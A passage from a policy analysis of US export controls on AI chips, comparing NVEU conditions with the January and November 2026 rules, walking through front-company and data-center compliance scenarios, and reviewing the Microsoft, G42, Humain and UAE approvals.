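BIS also maintains that part of the restriction dates from an October 2023 rule, which required a license for chips shipped "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight reports that, in BIS's view, this always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. If so, an NVEU holder could have violated the part 744 restrictions, and therefore paragraph 9, by renting most of a data center to a Chinese company for inference that paragraph 7 allowed.

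| | NVEU conditions | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | One approved country | China or Macau | Any data center abroad |
| Who answers to BIS | The data center company | The seller | The seller, then the data center if its customers change |
| Customer information | Current customers, twice a year | Intended users from eight places, at application | Records of the data center's screening |
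| Training | None of 10^26 operations or more outside Tier 1 | No limit on size | Counts toward 12,000,000 TPP |
| Inference for Chinese companies | Allowed | Allowed for users not otherwise barred | Counts toward 12,000,000 TPP |

### How a front company would fare

Suppose a Chinese AI developer sets up a company in Singapore. A Singaporean acquaintance holds all the shares on paper, and the developer pays its bills. The company rents 8,000 H100s in Nairobi, with a combined TPP of about 126.6 million, more than ten times the November limit.

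Under the NVEU, BIS would probably have received the company's name within about six months, but nothing linking it to China. The developer would have had little reason to hide its identity if it only wanted to run models, since it could have rented the chips openly. The front would not have helped it train a controlled model either, because nobody could do that in Nairobi. At 8,000 chips, the account would have passed 14 million chip-hours after 73 days, whoever owned it. The front would have been most useful for work that depended on the customer's identity, such as running models for the Chinese army. The Mumbai company would have had to discover that connection itself.

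A front company could have worked better at a data center in France. Paragraph 7 barred training for customers "headquartered" outside Tier 1 but did not mention their parents, so an Irish subsidiary of the Chinese developer might have been allowed to train there. BIS knew of the problem and, in the same diffusion rule, warned cloud providers about customers whose ultimate parent was outside Tier 1, so a French site would have taken a risk by ignoring the parent.

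The January 2026 rule does not apply to chips in Nairobi. The equivalent case under the rule is a software company in Shenzhen that rents H200s from a Chinese data center on behalf of a military institute. The seller has to list the company because it is in China, and BIS or another agency might recognize the name. If the company signs up after the license is issued, BIS may never learn of it.

The November 2026 rule addresses ownership and control most directly. When the Mumbai company next buys chips, the seller must find out whether anyone in China owns or controls the company's customers. A company register showing a Chinese parent would settle this immediately. The nominee shareholder would hide the ownership, but the developer's control would still count. To find it, the Mumbai company would have to look at who pays the bills and where the log-ins come from. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour,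 the rent is about $140 million a year, a remarkable sum for a new company with one shareholder. A provider that ignored such signs would struggle to argue later that it did not know about the developer's control.

The developer might instead use ten fronts, each renting 750 chips, just under the limit. Since all ten would be working for the same developer, the provider should count their computing power together, but it can do so only if it notices the link. The same applies to an independent Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese client, because the rule covers access provided "for" a Chinese company as well as to one.

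These checks are strongest when a data center wants more chips. If the Mumbai company already has all the chips it needs, no seller will ask about its customers. The company would have to identify the front company itself and then apply for a license to keep a customer worth $140 million a year.

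## Whether foreign operators could have met the conditions

No foreign operator ever completed the process, so the evidence is indirect. The conditions can be compared with an ordinary data center's existing protections and with the few Gulf projects that Washington licensed while the diffusion rule was not being enforced. The Gulf projects are the better evidence, but they were unusual because wealthy governments backed their owners, and neither government published the full security terms.

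### A gap assessment for a cloud company in Warsaw

Suppose a Polish cloud company owns 20,000 H100s in a rented hall outside Warsaw and wants 20,000 more. The total would just have fitted under the first NVEU ceiling. The company has ISO 27001 and SOC 2, the security certificates that commercial customers usually ask for. Its chips exchange data over Nvidia equipment, but Huawei switches connect the management computers and the offices. Poland was in Tier 2 and has no arrangement with the US government about protecting chips.

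| Obstacle | Who could remove it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei switches, guards, exit doors, windows, a security operations center | The company, with money | Good |
| Yearly attestation against FedRAMP High | An accredited auditor | Fair, but the date is uncertain |
| Government arrangement | Warsaw and Washington | Unknown |
| Staff vetting and customer lists | Staff, customers, and Polish and EU law | Partial, unless BIS accepted exceptions |

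A company could have met the largest group of conditions by spending money. If it rents out 60% of the chips at $2 an hour, it takes in about $210 million a year. Replacing 300 switches at an assumed $10,000 each costs $3 million. Staffing one post day and night takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so keeping two guards and two security analysts on every shift takes about 17 people, or 20 with holidays. At $50,000 each, 20 people cost $1 million a year. Even if the actual cost were five times the combined $4 million, it would be under a tenth of a year's revenue, though a young company with heavy debts might still struggle to pay it.

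The work would also interrupt the business. Each hour of full-site downtime costs about $24,000 in lost rent, so a badly planned two-day switchover would cost more than employing the extra staff for a year.

Existing ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports would have been of limited help to foreign operators. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks, but the company chooses the controls to suit those risks. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on controls the company designed. Neither kind of auditor checks the company against the 410 controls in the FedRAMP High baseline or the extra ones that BIS added. A company that had been through these audits would have had good records and practiced staff, but it would still have needed an auditor qualified for FedRAMP High. It might also have had to replace some of its encryption software, because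 FedRAMP expects products that have passed a US government testing program.

The company could do little about the missing arrangement except lobby the Polish government. Poland would also have had to consider its position in the EU, which controls trade policy but leaves national security to member states. The European Commission had already objected to the US dividing the bloc, and might not have welcomed separate deals by seventeen governments. The company therefore had a reason to delay construction, because without an arrangement the walls and guards would not have entitled it to any more chips.

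Existing customers were another problem because many cloud contracts promise confidentiality, and the company would have had to renegotiate them before sending BIS a list of names. European privacy law also makes it hard to hand over the names of private individuals at a foreign agency's request. An international agreement can provide a legal basis for sharing them, so a well-drafted arrangement between Poland and the United States might also have solved this problem. Without one, the company would have had to ask BIS to accept a list of business customers only.

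A customer renting all 20,000 existing chips and running them at 35% of peak speed could have reached the threshold for a controlled model in about 167 days. The company would have had to refuse that work or ask BIS for permission. Refusing would have been a real loss for a cloud provider that relies on a few large AI developers, and more spending on security would not have removed the restriction.

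After this assessment, the company might have decided not to apply. Twenty thousand more H100s have a TPP of about 316 million, or 40% of Poland's country cap. If enough of the cap remained, the seller could have requested an ordinary license, with a presumption of approval, and the company would have avoided most of Supplement No. 10. The conditions mattered most to operators that wanted more than the roughly 50,000 H100s their country could receive.

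### What companies and governments told BIS

BIS asked for comments on the diffusion rule in docket BIS-2025-0001 by 15 May 2025. The best-known objections, in the docket and outside it, concerned the limits on sales. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote before publication that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed the rule out without proper consultation, days before a change of president. The European Commission responded that the EU is an economic opportunity for the United States and poses no security risk.

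Two American companies took more interest in the security conditions. Brad Smith of Microsoft said in January 2025 that his company was confident it could comply fully with the rule's high security standards. He later argued for dropping the numerical limits but keeping requirements that chips go to secure, trustworthy data centers. Anthropic supported the rule in its April 2025 submission. It recommended letting Tier 2 countries with strong data center security obtain more chips through agreements between governments, and lowering the limit on small orders that needed no license.

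Microsoft and Anthropic both assumed that a good operator could meet the standards, but neither was a Tier 2 operator. Microsoft sells secure data centers and would have gained from a standard it was already close to meeting. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has consistently supported strict chip controls. Nvidia and Oracle, which took the other side, wanted to sell more chips or computing power abroad.

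A Tier 2 operator that doubted its own security had good reason not to say so, because BIS would have decided its application. Silence from such companies would therefore not show that they could comply.

### Were the conditions built for American cloud companies?

The diffusion rule gave newcomers a way to qualify. An applicant without a record could submit a credible plan, did not need a federal agency as sponsor, and had an extra year to meet the most expensive requirements. Lennart Heim, a researcher then at RAND who was sympathetic to the rule's aims, described the bargain as access to chips in return for better security. On that view, the expense was intentional, because better-protected data centers would be safer places for American technology.

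Hughes Hubbard & Reed, writing for possible applicants, said that companies in the middle tier were at a "significant disadvantage" unless they obtained an NVEU, and that the framework was designed to make data centers choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

The rule itself gave American cloud companies part of their advantage. Universal status spared its holders separate approvals for each country and the twice-yearly customer lists. But a French or Japanese provider could also have obtained it, and only American holders had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

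The security conditions in Supplement No. 10 were mostly the same for everyone, but some operators had already paid for the means to meet them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run cloud services with FedRAMP High authorization, so they had the documents, auditors and experienced staff. A foreign provider with no American federal customers had little reason to acquire these.

But their authorizations would not have covered a new site in Nairobi. Amazon's High authorization, for example, is for GovCloud, a separate set of data centers in the United States. At a foreign site Amazon would still have needed local guards, a suitable building and staff who could pass the vetting. Although its existing attestation would not have applied there, an American provider could have reused its software and procedures, which would probably have made compliance much cheaper.

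Some foreign companies had passed audits of similar difficulty, so a serious provider outside the United States could have prepared for a long technical audit. The French providers OVHcloud and Outscale have qualified services under SecNumCloud, France's scheme for sensitive government and business data. Germany's C5 standard also requires an outside auditor to check a cloud provider against a published list of controls. BIS would not have accepted these companies' certificates, because paragraph 14 required the American standard.

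SecNumCloud would also have created a conflict. It limits ownership by non-European companies and aims to protect customers from foreign laws, including American ones. A provider selling that protection would have found it awkward to promise BIS customer lists, open records and inspections. It could have separated the two businesses, but it would then have had to run two clouds.

Technical certificates also reveal little about ownership. Alibaba Cloud, part of a Chinese company, has passed a C5 audit and could never have received an NVEU. For many Tier 2 operators, links to China were probably harder to fix than weak passwords or missing guards:

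- Kenya chose Huawei in 2019 to build the data center at Konza, its planned technology city south of Nairobi. A company using that site would have had to replace its network equipment or move out.
- DayOne, which owns the very large site in Johor, Malaysia, began as the international arm of GDS, a data center company based in Shanghai. GDS still owned about a third of it when it took the new name in January 2025. If DayOne had applied for an NVEU, it would have had to explain or reduce that stake. As a mere landlord to a chip owner, it would have faced no ownership test of its own.
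- G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used Huawei equipment and held investments in China.

G42 is the most useful of the three because it tried to break these links.

### Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates

Microsoft obtained licenses before the foreign operators did, for chips that it owned itself. On 3 November 2025 it announced that licenses from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025, as GB300s.

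An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft based its equivalents on TPP, the two amounts total about 409 million TPP, or 25,800 H100s. That is about half of a Tier 2 country's cap and well below the first NVEU ceiling.

Axios reported in December 2024 that license terms required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes, people on the Entity List, and anyone working for the Chinese government or an organization headquartered in China. The reported terms were stricter in one way than paragraph 18, which concerned past employers, because nationality alone could be enough to keep a technician out.

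Microsoft said the September 2025 licenses were based on updated and stringent technology safeguards. Neither Microsoft nor the Commerce Department published a list of these safeguards, so outsiders cannot compare them with FedRAMP High or tell whether an independent auditor tested them. The licenses show that US officials were satisfied with an American company's security in a Tier 2 country. They are weaker evidence that a foreign operator could have met the conditions, because Microsoft brought its own staff, software and long experience with American regulators.

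Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. The two companies consulted the US and UAE governments and signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, in which G42 made binding promises about security, trade rules and responsible use of AI. This agreement is probably the closest thing to a model for the "arrangement" that BIS later left undefined. But paragraph 12 asked for an arrangement between governments, so a similar contract between companies might not have satisfied it.

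### G42, Humain and 35,000 chips each

G42 had begun to cut its ties to China before Microsoft invested. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Paragraph 3 later required much the same of every applicant, who had to remove Chinese equipment and follow American limits on investment in China.

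Almost two years passed after Xiao's announcement before G42 received a large approval to own chips. On 19 November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each. Politics and trade negotiations account for some of the delay, so the gap is a poor measure of how long the technical work took. Still, G42 had far more money and political support than most operators, so BIS's schedule for an ordinary applicant looks tight.

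The approvals were large even by NVEU standards. A GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000. Each company's 35,000 chips therefore total 1.4 billion TPP, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. The NVEU ceiling for that quarter was 1.58 billion. Using the higher 4-bit figure, a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, and each approval would have exceeded the ceiling by a third. On either figure, each approval exceeded the three-year cap for a whole country.

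| Recipient | Approval | Chips | H100 equivalents by TPP | What is public about security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Before 2025 | 21,500 A100 equivalents | About 6,800 | Reported limits on who may enter |
| Microsoft in the UAE | September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | About 19,100 | A general reference to safeguards |
| G42 | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | About 88,000 | "Rigorous" security and reporting requirements |
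| Humain | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | About 88,000 | The same |

Commerce conditioned the approvals on those security and reporting requirements and said that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements. G42 describes its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as a controlled setting for American chips. The public description comes from G42, though the approval suggests that US officials found the system good enough. People outside the government cannot tell whether those officials inspected the building, tested the computers or relied on documents.

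Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, so the company had a record of only six months when Commerce approved the chips. Under Supplement No. 10, it would have needed to rely on a credible plan. The approval suggests that officials were willing to trust a new company, but Humain had the backing of the Saudi state, which had just signed a series of technology and investment deals with the United States. A new private company in Kenya would have had neither advantage.

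Two foreign companies satisfied the US government, so critics of the rule cannot say that foreign companies were incapable of doing so. The two cases still don't prove supporters' view that the published conditions were workable, because nobody outside the process knows how many of those conditions the companies met.

### The UAE's new status in July 2026

In July 2026 BIS made a much broader change for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into Country Group A:5, which has the best access to license exceptions, and removed it from two groups that BIS uses for concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. The UAE is in none of the first four columns of Group A, which correspond to international agreements on export controls.

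Moving the UAE out of Country Group D:4 would normally have removed the license requirement for AI chips, because BIS was by then enforcing it only for buyers in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS therefore wrote that it would still require licenses for the UAE unless the recipient and every end user were on a new list of approved entities. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the rule mostly widened access to license exceptions and did not make controlled goods license-free for the whole country, as press reports had claimed.

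The new list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, which is easy to confuse with the NVEU application form, Supplement No. 8 to Part 748. It covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for AI chips only, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

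The eight American companies can also use an exception for other sensitive goods. BIS expects them to need it for thermal cameras and similar security equipment at their data centers.

The UAE's Ministry of Defense can now receive the chips itself without a license, which is a large change from the NVEU and its condition on military ties.

| | NVEU | UAE approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | The conditions in Supplement No. 10 | Case-by-case review, including compliance capabilities and track record |
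| Who decides | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, unanimously | The Commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser |
| Time limit | 30 days once all agencies have the complete file | 30 days from the request |
| Number of chips | A ceiling that rose by quarter | No number |
| Sites | Each address in the approval | Addresses for G42 and Core42 left blank |
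| Regular reports on AI chips | Twice a year | None set out |

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, as NVEU applicants had to. The two systems otherwise have little in common. The July rule has no cybersecurity or building standard, and National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the new approval process as "undefined". A private company in Dubai would know whom to ask but not what to build. NVEU applicants knew most of what to build, but they didn't know how their government could get an arrangement.

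G42 is in a stranger position, because BIS explained that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. BIS did not say in the rule whether moving the headquarters would be enough or whether American investors would also need control. The note under the list is stricter than the explanation. It ends both approvals on that date unless BIS gives notice, so a cautious G42 would ask for that notice even if it had already become American. The incentive to change nationality is not entirely new, because an American headquarters would have made G42 eligible for universal status under the diffusion rule.

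BIS based its trust in the UAE on the country's export control system, the military partnership and the presence of a BIS export control officer, who works with local authorities to watch for diversion. The officer can check shipments and visit sites, but BIS reports no inspections or test results for G42 in the rule. Ata (2026), in *US eases export controls on UAE*, quotes the UAE government's view that the decision reflects international confidence in its controls, which is stronger evidence about the diplomatic relationship than about any particular building.

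Ata also reports that the UAE had confirmed investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that Washington relaxed its controls significantly and that it is unclear what it received in return. Matching investment is a return of some kind, but it does not protect chips. An operator in a country that cannot invest on that scale would learn little from the UAE's example about how to qualify.

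The approval also means that BIS no longer has to approve each G42 order before the chips leave, though it can remove G42 from the list. Conditions in a license apply to the chips shipped under it. Chips that G42 receives through the list need no license, so any extra obligations would have to come from general export rules or from unpublished promises by the governments and companies.

The UAE had received its first batch of chips under the partnership before the July rule, according to an announcement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba in Gulf News. BIS also plans to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list. In practice, a few named buyers have free access, a company like MGX gets a favorable license review, and everyone else must go through the usual license application.

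### Did the November 2026 rule add the UAE?

Summaries of the November 2026 rule disagree about the UAE. BIS's own summary names the five countries newly subject to a license requirement, including Malaysia and Brazil, but not the UAE. Morrison Foerster lists the same five, along with the restored license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE is now in none of these groups, so a reader of either summary could conclude that chips can go there freely. But Holland & Knight describes a new license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

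Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) resolves most of the disagreement. The November rule preserves the July treatment, so most transfers of advanced chips to or within the UAE still need a license, BIS reviews the applications with a presumption of approval, and entities on the list need no license.

The same requirement can look new because of the wording of the July rule. The regulations covered the strongest AI chips in one paragraph and somewhat weaker ones in another, and BIS added the UAE by name only to the paragraph on the weaker chips. For the strongest, it relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations, and announced that it would continue to enforce it for the UAE. When BIS removed the worldwide requirement in November, it had to name the UAE in the paragraph on the strongest chips too. Otherwise a buyer in Dubai would have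 needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the best ones.

Buyers in the UAE needed licenses before November and still do, unless they are on the list, so in practice the UAE was not a sixth newly licensed country. However, the requirement for the strongest chips got its own place in the regulation.

The exceptions also differ. In Malaysia, an American-owned buyer needs no license if the seller files reports. In the UAE, an American-owned buyer is exempt only if it is on the list. The American cloud company CoreWeave could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a license but would need one in the UAE, even though the UAE has the better overall status. That license would probably be easy to get, given the presumption of approval.

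Saudi Arabia received no similar change and remains in Country Group D:4. Humain therefore still needs licenses, and Commerce can attach new conditions each time Humain wants more chips. This gives Humain less certainty than G42 has, but it lets the United States keep asking about security regularly.

Listed companies must also still comply with the limit on renting to Chinese customers. As Legal 500 notes, approval for the UAE does not override the new data center controls. If G42 rented more than 12 million TPP (about 300 GB300s at the 8-bit figure) to companies with Chinese parents, it would need a license like any other data center operator. G42 would therefore have to check who owns its customers, even though BIS no longer checks its orders.

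The status can also be reversed. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in November that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower rank in the export control system. That gives the UAE government itself a reason to supervise G42, since the whole country could lose its position over one company's violation.
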